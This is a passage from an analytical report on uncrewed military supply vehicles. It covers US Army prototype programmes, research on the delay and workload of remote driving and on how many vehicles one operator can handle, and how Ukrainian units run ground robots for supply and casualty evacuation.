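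It is also taking part in the Infantry Last Tactical Mile project, which the Army announced on 11 August 2026. The other companies are Maren-Go, Overland AI, Hendrick's Motorsports, American Rheinmetall and HDT. *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations* (John, 2026) says their vehicles must work beyond the operator's line of sight, carry supplies, evacuate casualties and extend the radio network to the front line.

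Each of the six companies will deliver four prototypes, 24 in total (Breaking Defense's *Army awards 6 companies prototype contracts for last tactical mile program* (2026)). Overland's vehicle is a modified Polaris off-road buggy. American Rheinmetall is offering a version of its Mission Master robot and says the Marines, who already have it, love it. Soldiers from an Army unit will give their opinions of the prototypes in an early-2027 assessment, and the Army intends to use those opinions when it decides on production.

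Companies are building more designs than the Army has so far promised to buy. At the AUSA trade show in October 2026, AM General, GM Defense, Oshkosh and others exhibited large uncrewed vehicles derived from crewed ones. Shephard (2026) noted few concrete opportunities to sell them, the largest being Project Sustainment.

### What soldiers and testers found in Hawaii

From 4 to 13 November 2026, soldiers in Hawaii tried out supply vehicles from six companies. In comments reported by MeriTalk, the officers in charge later described several problems but gave no figures for breakdowns, distances or how often a soldier had to step in.

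Colonel Shermoan Daiyan, whose office assesses new technology for the Army, said that some vehicles moved poorly over the terrain and some were top-heavy, but did not say which. Daiyan thinks a vehicle that struggles in Hawaiian jungle could still be useful in Europe, and the Army is collecting data from several events to see what works where. Poor mobility is a more serious problem in an uncrewed vehicle because nobody is aboard to dig it out or attach a winch cable.

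The soldiers also questioned electric drive, a selling point of some of the newer designs. It is quiet, but the batteries have to be shipped across the Pacific and lose performance in Arctic cold. Until batteries improve, some soldiers preferred engines that burn JP-8, the military's standard fuel, though the enemy may hear them. A hybrid could drive quietly for the last part of the trip and use JP-8 for the rest, but it would have two power systems to carry and maintain.

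Such a vehicle may save the most labour when evacuating casualties. Colonel Jeremy Schunke of U.S. Army Pacific said that moving one wounded soldier can take four others, who soon tire in the heat. A small vehicle could free all four, or three if a medic has to walk beside it.

Companies have about 45 days to improve their vehicles before an operational assessment, in which the Army will use them on missions it plans with the unit. The prototype awards are worth up to $2 million each, and the Army may buy from one to three of the companies. Soldiers have the largest say in which companies advance, but cost and ease of production also count.

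*US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic* (Peck, 2026) reported on 2 December that the Army plans winter experiments at Camp Ripley in Minnesota, provisionally in March 2027. The tests are for the 11th Airborne Division, which trains to fight in the Arctic. The robots will carry supplies from a supply point to soldiers in the field and across snow-covered ground, according to UA.News' *US Army to test cargo-delivery robots in winter conditions*. Testers will assess payload, how the robots handle slopes and obstacles, and how easily soldiers can load and unload them. The Army concedes that testing in a Minnesota winter cannot replace testing in the Arctic.

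### What an army gains and loses by leaving out the cab

The PLS with an ATV-S kit is optionally crewed, but many of the machines at the 2026 trade show have no cab. They are nicknamed "skateboards" because they consist of a flat deck on four wheels. AM General's version is a Humvee chassis with a cargo deck in place of the crew compartment, with room for four pallets of 1.2 by 1 metre. Buyers can add a remote-controlled crane for loading, or replace the cargo with a drone launcher or an air-defence gun.

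The clearest benefit of leaving out the cab is lower weight. Unlike an optionally crewed truck, a skateboard needs no seats, windscreen, heater, pedals, steering column or crew armour, though its engine and electronics may still need some armour. The designer can use the saving to carry more cargo or to make the vehicle lighter and easier to pull out of a ditch.

The saving in cost is harder to judge. AM General describes its vehicle as low-cost, and American Rheinmetall promises trucks that are affordable and "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose in combat, but these are company claims about prototypes. The parts removed with the cab are fairly cheap apart from any armour, while the sensors and computers that replace the driver can be expensive. A shared chassis may save more than removing the cab, because the Army already has Humvees, along with mechanics and spare parts for them.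 AM General is also looking at converting old Humvees.

New Atlas' *US Army backs stealthy robotic trucks to transform military logistics* describes trucks from American Rheinmetall and Harbinger that have no cabs or manual steering. It reports company claims that the trucks will be quieter and give off much less heat, reducing the **signature** by which an enemy can find them. Both advantages come from the hybrid drive, which a truck with a cab could also have. Removing the cab lowers the truck's outline, at least until soldiers stack cargo on the deck. That cargo would also sit fairly high above the wheels, which could cause the kind of instability testers saw in Hawaii.

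If a vehicle without a cab fails, a soldier can't climb in and drive it away, which would be the simplest solution. A soldier nearby can restart the computer or try a hand-held controller. If neither works, the vehicle needs a tow, which may be awkward if the power has failed and the steering and brakes respond only to electronic commands. A separate emergency controller, with its own battery and a cable to the steering and brakes, might be a reasonable compromise because it would weigh much less than a cab.

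The value of a cab depends on where the vehicle breaks down and what it is carrying. A PLS with a trailer holds up to 33 tons of cargo and can block a main supply route for every truck behind it, so being able to drive it away is worth the weight of a cab. Near the front, a soldier who climbed into a stranded vehicle would become a target, so abandoning a few pallets of water may be better. Abandoning ammunition that the enemy could use is harder to justify, and abandoning a wounded soldier is harder still. The Army wants some of these vehicles to carry both supplies and casualties, so a vehicle cheap enough to abandon on the way forward may have to be rescued if it breaks down on the way back with wounded soldiers aboard.

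A truck with a cab is also a safer investment, because soldiers can still drive it if the self-driving software disappoints. After the Fort Polk project ended, the Army could go back to using the trucks with drivers. A skateboard has no cab, so if its software disappoints, the Army can only drive it by remote control. The converted Humvees might be an exception if their cabs have been kept.

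## One operator and several vehicles: what research on remote driving shows

A remote operator sees the road with a slight delay, and remote driving greatly reduces the number of soldiers an army needs only if each operator looks after several vehicles at once. Most research on these problems concerns civilian cars and trucks, but the US Army has also tested crews who controlled robots from a moving vehicle.

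### From the camera to the wheels

Each step in remote driving adds delay. A camera captures an image, a computer compresses it, a network carries it to the control station, and another computer decompresses and displays it. The operator reacts, the command travels back over the network, and motors in the vehicle turn the wheels or apply the brakes.

In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues (2025) measured these delays in a Kia Soul in Luxembourg City, connected through an ordinary 5G phone. The operator's screen showed events an average of 202 milliseconds after they happened. A command and the car's reply together took only 47 milliseconds, so most of the video delay probably came from processing the images rather than from the radio. The steering could lag up to 750 milliseconds behind the operator's wheel. The researchers considered the system safe only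 below 20 km/h.

A simple formula shows how far a vehicle travels before the operator sees what its camera has seen:

distance travelled blind = speed × delay

At 40 km/h, a vehicle travels 3.3 metres during a delay of 0.3 seconds. If the worst steering lag in Luxembourg followed the average video delay, the total delay would be 0.95 seconds, and the vehicle would travel more than 10 metres. The operator's reaction time would add to that distance, as it would for a driver in the cab.

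An operator can learn to steer early if the delay is always the same. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier research in which small, steady delays caused less trouble than strongly varying ones. In Luxembourg, the video delay ranged from about 150 to more than 300 milliseconds, though some of this variation may be measurement error. At 40 km/h, the car would have been from about 1.7 to more than 3.3 metres ahead of its position in the video. Some control stations have a predictive display, which marks where the vehicle should be by now, but the mark is only accurate if the display estimates the delay correctly.

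Sharper video makes driving easier but needs more bandwidth. Major General Glenn Dean, who ran the US Army's ground combat vehicle programmes, wanted the equivalent of 4K video over a long range with very little delay. Satellites would provide the range, Dean said in Breaking Defense's *Army looks to limit early Robotic Combat Vehicle missions*, but could push the delay above 250 milliseconds. Operators may then overcorrect, turning the wheel further because they can't yet see the effect of the first turn.

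The Army also cannot reserve a large part of its radio network for robots, because other users need it. Driving five trucks remotely takes five video streams, while a leader-follower convoy with a remotely driven lead truck could need only one, plus the much smaller amount of data that describes the lead truck's path.

Even with a perfect link, a remote driver would miss much of what a driver in the vehicle senses. Soldiers who drove experimental combat robots at Fort Carson in Colorado could not feel soft ground or a dangerous slope, and they heard nothing because the robots had no microphones, according to Breaking Defense's *Robots & Puddles* (2020). The robots' sensors also could not distinguish a shallow puddle from a deep one.

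Remote drivers have similar trouble on city streets. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analysed 183 occasions in Las Vegas when a safety driver in the car stepped in because of the remote driver's performance. It lists delay and the lack of physical feedback among the problems to fix. The lack of feedback is more dangerous on a hillside track than on a level street, because a remote driver who cannot feel the slope could tip over a truck carrying 16 tons of ammunition.

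### Steering the vehicle or giving it a path

An operator can also help without steering. Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems*, set out the usual distinction. In remote driving, a person drives in real time. In remote assistance, the vehicle does the driving and a person supplies information when its software cannot continue. Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles*, describe several methods:

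- **Direct control:** ordinary teleoperation, in which the operator does all the driving.
- **Shared control:** the operator does the same, but the vehicle overrides commands that would cause a collision.
- **Trajectory guidance:** the operator sends a path and a speed, and the vehicle follows them. In one version, each piece of path is a few metres long, and the vehicle stops at the end unless the operator has added another.
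- **Waypoint guidance:** the operator clicks on points in an image or map, and the vehicle works out the exact path. In one version, the points mark out a corridor that the vehicle must stay inside.
- **Interactive path planning:** the software suggests several paths and the operator picks one.

With the last three methods, the vehicle does its own steering, so half a second of delay may make it set off late but does not make it weave. However, these methods need more of the vehicle's software to work. If a truck has stopped because its software misclassified tall grass as a rock, a new set of waypoints through the grass may only make it stop again. The operator would have to drive it directly or mark the grass as free space, a method known as perception modification.

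*Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues, 2024) cites a simulator study in which trajectory guidance worked better than direct control with delay and on slippery ground, but took longer. Other studies in the review found fewer collisions with shared control than with direct control.

A remote operator cannot fix every failure. Brecht and colleagues use a tally of 2,629 occasions when self-driving cars in California dropped out of automated mode. Faults in a software component or in the actuators (the motors that move the controls) caused 272 of these, about one in ten. Brecht and colleagues do not expect remote help to solve such faults, so someone would have to go to the vehicle.

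### Four requests at the same time

In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) had 23 people guide simulated automated cars through road works. Between one and four cars needed help at once, and participants had two minutes to get them all through by drawing a path with the mouse, clicking on waypoints or choosing from suggested paths. The cars controlled their own speed and avoided collisions, and the simulation had no network delay.

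Average workload on a 20-point scale rose from 5.5 with one car to 7.8 with two, 8.9 with three and 9.5 with four. Participants also missed more requests and left cars waiting longer. Each car strayed about 25 percent further from the centre of its lane with four requests than with one.

Average workload was 6.1 for choosing a suggested path, 8.0 for setting waypoints and 9.7 for drawing. Drawing also led to the most missed requests, and the gap was widest with four cars. This is a problem for an army, because the easiest method depends on software that can find good paths by itself. Such software can suggest lanes through road works, but it may have none to suggest on a bombed road or a forest track.

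The participants were on average 24 years old and had no experience of remote control. Such samples are common. *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026), a field study with full-size vehicles, had 18 participants of about the same age, 13 of them with little or no experience. Trained soldiers should do better, but they would also have to deal with delay, fatigue and an enemy.

### How many vehicles can one operator look after?

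**Span of control** is the number of vehicles one person can supervise or drive. Robotics researchers estimate it from how long a vehicle runs unattended and how long the operator then needs to help it.

vehicles per operator = (time unattended + time per intervention) ÷ time per intervention

If each truck runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, it takes up a tenth of an operator's time, so one operator can look after ten trucks.

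This is an upper limit because it assumes that the operator never rests and that each truck needs help just as the previous one drives off. It also leaves out the time needed to understand a new situation. If the operator spends a minute looking around before each minute of help, each intervention takes two minutes and the limit falls to (9 + 2) ÷ 2, or 5.5 trucks.

Because several trucks may need help at once, a careful commander would assign each operator fewer trucks than the formula allows. If each of ten trucks needs help a tenth of the time, at random, two or more will need it at once about 26 percent of the time. With five trucks, this falls to about 8 percent.

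The calculation does not hold during an attack because the trucks no longer stop independently. A bomb, a roadblock or a burning vehicle can halt all ten within seconds. The unattended time is then zero, and the formula gives one truck per operator. If one operator helps the trucks in turn at a minute each, the last truck waits nine minutes and the average wait is four and a half. In Vietnam in 1967, attackers destroyed or damaged 30 vehicles of one convoy in ten minutes.

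Civilian robotaxis had a similar problem in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm. Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and some cars held up traffic while they waited. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software.

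Waymo normally needs few remote agents for its fleet. In February 2026 it had about 70 on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to Waymo's *advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026). If the whole fleet were on the road and each request took a minute, the agents could keep up only if each car ran for at least 42 minutes between requests, on average. The actual interval is not public. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies answered a US senator's questions about remote assistance, but none disclosed how often its staff step in.

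The order in which staff free stalled vehicles also matters. Stanford CIS pointed out that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. On a narrow road, a convoy operator would have even less choice about the order, because the trucks in the middle cannot move until those at one end do.

If the road behind is clear, the operator could reverse the whole column with a single command instead of ten separate interventions. The Fort Polk software could already reverse a whole convoy with trailers. Such a command would not help once wrecks had blocked the road at both ends.

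### Road freight in the Netherlands

If the operator drives the truck for the whole trip, savings can come only from the time it stands still. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (Madadi, Nadi and colleagues, 2023) simulated this for deliveries in the Dutch province of South Holland. While one truck was loading or unloading, its operator could drive another. Operators could drive for at most four and a half hours before a 45-minute break, and needed up to three minutes to take over a truck.

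| Operators per truck | Hours of service | Average wait for an operator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 9 | Almost none |
| 0.5 | 9 | 4 to 10 minutes |
| 0.3 | 9 | 85 minutes per queue, in the worst case tested |
| About 0.3 | 24 | 4 to 12 minutes |

The same ratio worked far better over 24 hours because the trips were more spread out. In a convoy, however, all the trucks leave together and need drivers at the same time, so ten directly driven trucks need ten operators while they are moving.

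Convoys that depart at different times could share operators, but this would save few operators. In the earlier example, the trucks are driving for six hours of an eight-hour trip, so even perfectly staggered departures would require three operators for every four trucks, before allowing for rest breaks. Madadi and colleagues also counted only the driving, so their estimate of staff savings leaves out the people needed to do a driver's other jobs.

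### How many soldiers each robot needed

The US Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle experiments provide the best public figures for remote control from a moving vehicle. The Army cancelled that vehicle in 2025, but crews would face much the same problems with supply trucks.

At Fort Carson in 2020, soldiers in two modified Bradleys controlled four robots converted from old troop carriers. Each robot needed two operators, one to drive and one to handle the gun and sensors. Shephard Media's *US Army outlines robotic combat vehicle test plans* gives the planned crew of each control vehicle as a driver, a gunner and four soldiers in the rear, which makes six soldiers for every two robots.

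The operators were busy because they had to send reports and coordinate casualty evacuation as well as drive and aim. The Army considered putting an experienced sergeant over each pair of robots, which would have raised the number of soldiers again. But it hoped that by 2035 one person would control 12 robots.

Two years later, at Fort Hood in Texas, the Army used six control vehicles and 12 robots. Aliotta (2022), in *1-7 Cav support Army senior leaders with robotic vehicles' decision-making*, reports that the first experiment had shown the Army still needed a dependable control link, stabilised sensors and weapons, and robots that could move by themselves. Crews of two could drive, shoot and communicate, but they would need technology to reduce their mental load on long missions.

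In early 2024, five soldiers in one vehicle controlled two robots at Fort Irwin in California. That July, a cavalry unit tried to control four robots from two vehicles and found that it needed a third vehicle. *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units* (Lacdan, 2024) explains that the platoon had to operate across different radio networks, which made the task harder than driving alone. *More soldiers, control vehicles may be required* (Breaking Defense, 2024) estimates that the third vehicle added five soldiers.

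| Experiment | Control vehicles | Robots | Soldiers in control vehicles | Soldiers per robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Carson, 2020 | 2 | 4 | 12 (planned) | 3 |
| Fort Hood, 2022 | 6 | 12 | Not reported | – |
| Fort Irwin, early 2024 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Cavalry unit, from July 2024 | 3 | 4 | 15, if each carried five | 3.75 |

An unarmed supply truck would need no gunner, so four operators in a control vehicle could each drive one truck directly. With the control vehicle's own driver, that makes five soldiers for four trucks, compared with eight in ordinary crews of two. Moving a whole convoy this way would still take more soldiers than a leader-follower convoy, in which the two soldiers in the lead truck can bring four followers with them and carry cargo of their own.

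The operators would not be far from danger either. At Fort Irwin they had to stay within 1,000 to 2,000 metres of the robots in open country, and within about 500 metres among trees or buildings. If trucks were 100 metres apart, a control vehicle in the middle of a column could reach ten trucks ahead and ten behind in the open with a range of 1,000 metres, but only five each way in a forest. Radios that relay one another's signals would extend the range, and a column of trucks is well suited to this.

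More recent experiments are more encouraging but test something different. In an Army Research Laboratory simulation, 13 soldiers, still a large crew for the number of machines, operated a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft and a shared set of small drones for two weeks. The workload they reported stayed stable as the missions became more complex, according to Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026).

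In another trial, a squad-sized unit ran ten FireAnts, 27-kilogram ground robots that can coordinate their movements (El Español, *EEUU ensaya el blindado del futuro*, 2026). A squad usually has about nine soldiers, so there was roughly one robot per soldier. Neglecting a 27-kilogram robot is also less risky than neglecting a loaded truck, which may block the road if something goes wrong.

### Unmapped roads and jammed radio

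The formula for distance travelled blind and the queue calculation hold anywhere. Colley and colleagues' finding that workload rises with simultaneous requests should also apply to soldiers. If anything, soldiers' workload would be higher, because the simulated cars had a perfect link and avoided collisions by themselves.

The civilian ratios are much less likely to apply to military trucks. A Waymo agent can look after dozens of cars because the cars seldom need help on streets the company knows well. Unmapped construction sites can stop self-driving cars, and military trucks may normally drive on unmapped routes. If each truck needed two minutes of help after every three minutes of driving, one operator could manage two or three trucks.

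The delay measured in Luxembourg also depends on a working mobile network with nearby base stations. Near the front, an army may have to choose between a short-range radio, which keeps operators close to the enemy, and a satellite link with a longer delay.

Civilian safety rules suit military convoys even less well. According to research cited by Colley and colleagues, a remote takeover is safe only below about 10 mph (16 km/h) or once the vehicle has pulled over. Slowing down so that a remote operator can take over is sensible for a taxi, but in an ambush it may be what the attackers want.

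Giving the truck a path helps under jamming because a path, unlike continuous video, is a short message that may get through during a gap in the interference. With 200 metres of path stored, a truck at 40 km/h can drive for another 18 seconds after losing the link. A longer path would cover a longer interruption, but the operator would have chosen the far end from an older or less detailed picture. Under constant jamming, no new path arrives, and the truck can only follow the instructions it already has.

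## Ukraine's supply robots and the people who run them

In October 2026, Ukrainian ground robots completed about a thousand supply and evacuation missions a day. Remote operators did most of the driving, amid jamming and drone attacks.

The robots work on the last tactical mile, which in Ukraine can be a strip of contested ground 15 kilometres deep. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes how supplies cross it without robots. Trucks unload at distribution points in the rear, pickups carry the loads further, then all-terrain vehicles or motorcycles take them, and soldiers carry them the last stretch on foot. Loads get smaller with each transfer, and each transfer creates a pattern that Russian reconnaissance can detect. First-person-view (FPV) drones, small attack drones that a pilot flies using video from an onboard camera, have made much of this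 route too dangerous for any vehicle with a driver on board.

### One run, from request to return

A supply run begins with a request from troops at a forward position. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, one of the most experienced users of robots, software processes these requests and schedules the deliveries. In Vector's *UGVs Are Basically Glovo at War* (2026), Viktor Pavlov, an officer in the brigade's robot battalion, compares the system to the food-delivery service Glovo. An operator in the 33rd Mechanized Brigade said that soldiers sometimes go several days without food or water before a delivery.

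A planner then chooses the route. In one sector near Kharkiv, only two roads are usable, and Russian drones patrol both. The planner also has to match the load to the battery, because a heavier load shortens the range, and avoid swamps, steep slopes and mines that would stop the model being used. An officer of the Third Army Corps lists these limits in LB.ua's *If there’s a chance to replenish supplies at positions* (2026).

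Frontliner's *Robotic warfare* describes a night delivery by Khartiia, a corps of Ukraine's National Guard. In the evening, mechanics loaded a Tarhan robot onto a trailer behind a pickup and covered it with a tarpaulin. After an hour's drive, the pickup stopped for a chief sergeant with the call sign Demon, who used to deliver the supplies himself. Soldiers loaded nearly 200 kilograms of ammunition, water, energy drinks and cigarettes, then put on helmets and body armour for the last stretch of road.

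They worked quickly at the launch site because a drone could strike at any moment. Demon phoned the operator, who was dozens of kilometres away, and waved into the robot's camera. About a minute later, the robot rolled off the trailer and drove into the dark at roughly eight kilometres an hour.

A reporter for the policy institute CEPA watched a similar run by the 92nd Assault Brigade. The van driver, Ruslan, hides under trees when he sees an enemy drone. He carries a shotgun but often decides not to fire, because the drone may be carrying a large explosive. One soldier drove the robot and another navigated. Russian jamming often blocks satellite positioning, so the crew steers by the trees, towers and roads visible in video from a Mavic, a small camera drone flying overhead. The robot reached the front in less than an hour. Soldiers hurried out of a dugout and took the supplies, and the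 robot drove back towards the van.

Some robots carry a wounded soldier on the way back from a supply run. Colonel Ihor Plis of the Medical Forces Command says that evacuation often depends on these runs and that a casualty may wait several days for one (Glavcom's *Яку частку медичних евакуацій на фронті забезпечують роботи* (2026)).

The table combines the jobs from several units, so no single run necessarily had all of them.

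| Job | Where the person works | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and command | Workshop or operations centre | Low |
| Preparing and charging the robot | Workshop in the rear | Low |
| Driving the van or pickup | Road to the launch site | Drones overhead |
| Loading and launching | Loading point and launch site | Drones, while the team is in the open |
| Driving and navigating the robot | From under 10 to dozens of kilometres behind the front | Depends on the distance |
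| Flying the camera drone | Not reported | Not reported |
| Unloading | The forward position | In the open for as long as unloading takes |
| Freeing a stuck robot | Wherever it stopped | Up to several kilometres on foot under drones |

The low end of the range for operators' distance from the front comes from a soldier of the 20th "Lubart" Brigade, who works in a basement less than 10 kilometres away, according to UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission*. The 92nd tries to keep its people at least five kilometres back whenever a robot can do the job. Soldiers who unload the robots cannot keep that distance, nor can anyone who has to walk to a stranded one.

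### From 7,511 missions in January to 31,398 in October

The Ministry of Defence publishes a monthly count of logistics and evacuation missions by ground robots, which Ukrinform's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026) gives in full. The count rose every month, from 7,511 in January 2026 to 16,663 in June and 31,398 in October, for a ten-month total of about 171,000.

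Units have an incentive to report their robot missions because verified missions earn points that they can spend on equipment in an online marketplace. They log each mission in DELTA, the military's battlefield software, and specialists from Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster, verify it. By early June 2026 the National Guard had earned nearly 23,000 points for robot missions, worth over 100 million hryvnias, or about 4,300 hryvnias per point.

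Verification makes invented missions less likely, but the count may still exaggerate the growth. The scheme was new in December 2025, when 82 units joined in two weeks, according to the ministry's *DELTA expands mission reporting and result tracking for ground robotic systems*. Some of the later increase could come from units that were already using robots before they began to report. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) says that units log successful missions. If that is right, the count leaves out failures, and more robots set out than it shows.

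Most of the growth between January and June came from new users. Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* (2026) reports that the number of units with robots rose from 117 to 230. Missions per unit rose only from about 64 to 72 a month.

The weight delivered is less certain. The ministry's *Machines instead of people* (2026) gives a typical load of 200 to 300 kilograms. If every October mission had carried that much, the total would be 6,300 to 9,400 tonnes, but some missions were evacuations. One US PLS truck with a trailer carries about 30 tonnes, as much as 100 to 150 of these robots. The robots are good at supplying small, scattered positions but could not replace the trucks that fill the depots behind those positions.

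The 3rd Assault Brigade reports that its robots carried 30 tonnes in January 2025 and 300 tonnes a year later. At 200 to 300 kilograms a trip, 300 tonnes would take 1,000 to 1,500 trips, or 13 to 20 percent of all the missions the ministry counted in January 2026. That is a large share for one brigade but plausible, since the ministry's *Over 9,000 frontline missions in March* (2026) ranks the brigade first among all units by points earned that month.

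The commander of the same brigade's robots told Kyiv Post in November 2025 that they delivered ten tonnes to forward positions in a typical week, and up to 370 tonnes across the brigade in a month. These figures are hard to reconcile, because ten tonnes a week is only about 43 a month. The larger figure may include loads that robots moved between points further back.

Few units move this much. One battalion in the Azov Corps delivers over 40 tonnes a month. The whole National Guard delivered 1,477 tonnes by robot from January to early June 2026, or about 280 tonnes a month (InternetUA's *Наземні роботизовані комплекси змінюють логістику і тактику сучасного бою* (2026)). That is slightly less than the 3rd Assault Brigade alone reports.

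### What share of supplies goes by robot?

Ukrainian commanders and reporters give shares from 40 to 90 percent, but they are measuring different things.

| Unit or place | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Khartiia corps | Almost 80% | Supply of the forward area |
| Khartiia corps | About 40% | Supply within five kilometres |
| 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment | Up to 90% | The regiment's own deliveries |
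| 3rd Assault Brigade | 80% | The brigade's logistics operations |
| Pokrovsk and Myrnohrad | 90% | Logistics operations in the two cities |
| Several brigades | 50–80% | Frontline deliveries by ground robots and aerial drones together |

Both Khartiia figures come from its commander, Ihor Obolienskyi, in Delo.ua's *Роботи забезпечують 80% логістики на нашій ділянці фронту*. The five-kilometre distance is presumably measured from the front line. The share halves there because Russian forces look for ways to hit the robots. Obolienskyi said a machine costing over a million hryvnias and carrying 250 to 300 kilograms is no longer effective from three kilometres, so the corps is making lighter robots in greater numbers. The 21st Regiment belongs to the same corps but specialises in uncrewed systems, which helps to explain its higher share.

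Aerial drones and soldiers on foot carry much of what ground robots do not over the last few kilometres. Bidochko reports that heavy aerial drones bring some of the most forward positions almost all their food, water and ammunition. The 92nd's robots cannot reach certain forested areas, so soldiers carry supplies there by hand. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s war logistics go robotic in battle zones* gives a range of 50 to 80 percent, which cannot be compared with the others because it includes aerial drones.

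The figures for the 3rd Assault Brigade and the two cities come from Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine, writing for the Modern War Institute. Pavlov had gone further in July 2025, saying that drones had almost completely replaced traditional logistics in the brigade (Media Center Ukraine's *3rd Assault Brigade revolutionizes logistics* (2025)). His often-quoted figure of 95 percent is a different measure, the share of his unit's robot work that is logistics.

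These figures come from units that adopted robots early and have reason to be proud of it, and none describes the whole army. In April 2026, then defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov set a goal to move all frontline supplies by robot, according to Defense News' *Ukraine ramps up ground robot production to spare soldiers, haul ammo* (2026). A month or two later, a battalion commander told Euromaidan Press that most brigades still had no working robot unit, although by November almost every brigade had a robot company or battalion.

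The gap is even wider for casualty evacuation. Kyiv Post reports that robots evacuate about 80 percent of the 3rd Assault Brigade's wounded, and Bidochko reports that they now evacuate all of them. Plis says robots carry out 0.25 to 0.3 percent of all medical evacuations at the front. The medical command's figure may include sick soldiers and people wounded well behind the forward positions, who can leave by car. Even so, the brigade is clearly far from typical.

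### Batteries, mud and spare parts

In Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats*, the 33rd Brigade's crew said batteries were their main problem. According to the manual, one charge lasts 20 kilometres, but deep mud and snow use it up much faster. Charging a battery takes about four hours. Sometimes the robot makes it only one way, and the crew loses six to eight hours to charging while new requests arrive.

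At walking pace, about five kilometres an hour, the robot would take four hours to cover the 20-kilometre range given in its manual, so it could drive for at most half the day on one battery, and for much less in mud. A spare battery would be a cheap way to make more deliveries with the same robot, but units find it hard to buy one. A manager at the company that makes the Ravlyk robot said that customers beg for a second battery in the standard package, because ordering one separately takes more permissions than ordering a new robot.

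New robots seldom arrive ready for use. The 92nd needs about a week to adapt each one, and Khartiia's technicians solder in extra communication modules, program the systems and do test runs. Many models come without night-vision cameras or a satellite terminal. Soldiers estimate that the army has close to 200 models, so a mechanic who knows one model well may have no parts for another.

To simplify repairs, the 93rd Brigade uses at most ten robot models and fits them with its own standard control board. Relying on one or two manufacturers would simplify repairs further, but a missile strike on a factory or a late shipment from China could then leave the unit without robots. Buying from many manufacturers spreads that risk but makes supplying parts what one commander called a "logistical hell".

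Brigades do much of the repair work themselves. Rivero describes workshops inside the uncrewed-systems battalions where ten to twelve people make replacement parts and can return a machine to service within hours. US bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan, by contrast, shipped broken robots back to Massachusetts. A Lithuanian volunteer organisation has developed a mobile workshop, costing about $36,000, that brings two technicians, a 3D printer and welding equipment to within kilometres of the front. Repairing robots there saves time but puts the technicians closer to the enemy.

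### Getting a stuck robot back

When a robot gets stuck, its operator can only try different movements and watch the screen. In the 3rd Assault Brigade's control centre, a reporter saw a team spin a stuck robot's tracks until it came free. The team did not find out what had caught it. The 33rd's operator sees only through the front camera.

When this fails, soldiers may have to go out to the robot. Soldiers of the 33rd walk several kilometres under the threat of FPV drones to reach one that has a flat battery or is stuck in mud. Robot deliveries are meant to keep soldiers out of the open, but on one occasion they had to work there, cleaning mud off the machine and getting it moving just two metres at a time.

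The 92nd's engineers instead welded a hook to a Termit robot, which they named Mr. Hook and use to tow other robots. On the night of the CEPA visit, the robot it was towing weighed about 120 kilograms, or nearly 270 with its load. The operator needed several attempts to hook it, then brought both robots back to the van. Khartiia has also converted a Tarhan into a tow vehicle, and used it to carry a wounded soldier out along a 12-kilometre route, as Hubina (2025) reports in *Khartiia Brigade successfully evacuates wounded soldier thanks to ground robot*.

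A remote operator can therefore take over some vehicle recovery, which is easier because the robots are light. A hook will not free a loaded PLS truck, and towing can further damage even a small robot if a cable is wound tightly into its tracks. Mr. Hook also needs its own driver, and if it gets stuck, both robots must be recovered.

Supplies sometimes fail to arrive whatever the crew does. In April 2026, a scandal broke out over soldiers of the 14th Mechanised Brigade left without food and water near Kupiansk. Russian strikes on river crossings had disrupted supply, and commanders had concealed the problem. The officer who spoke to LB.ua advises positions to keep at least five to seven days of supplies in reserve. Building that reserve takes extra deliveries in quiet periods, when batteries and robots may already be short.

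### Radio, satellite and mesh links

Units use several kinds of control link, and each fails for different reasons.

- **Direct radio** needs a fairly clear path between the antennas and is vulnerable to jamming. Friendly equipment can interfere with it too. On some foreign-made robots, the radio control stopped working when a Ukrainian drone flew nearby.
- **Satellite internet**, usually Starlink, lets an operator work from far away. Its terminal uses satellite positioning to find its own location, so heavy jamming can cut the connection, and trees weaken it.
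- **A mesh network** passes the signal between several radios, so that it can take another route if one of them fails. The 92nd's links typically reach about seven kilometres, or up to 30 with a transmitter on a small aircraft. It sometimes sends a second robot forward as a relay.
- **Fibre-optic cable** cannot be jammed by radio, but it can snag or break.

A robot on the 92nd's supply run had 16 connection points and could switch automatically to the best one. This protects the robot better than strengthening a single link would, because jamming that blocks one link may leave another working. It also gives the workshop more equipment to install and maintain.

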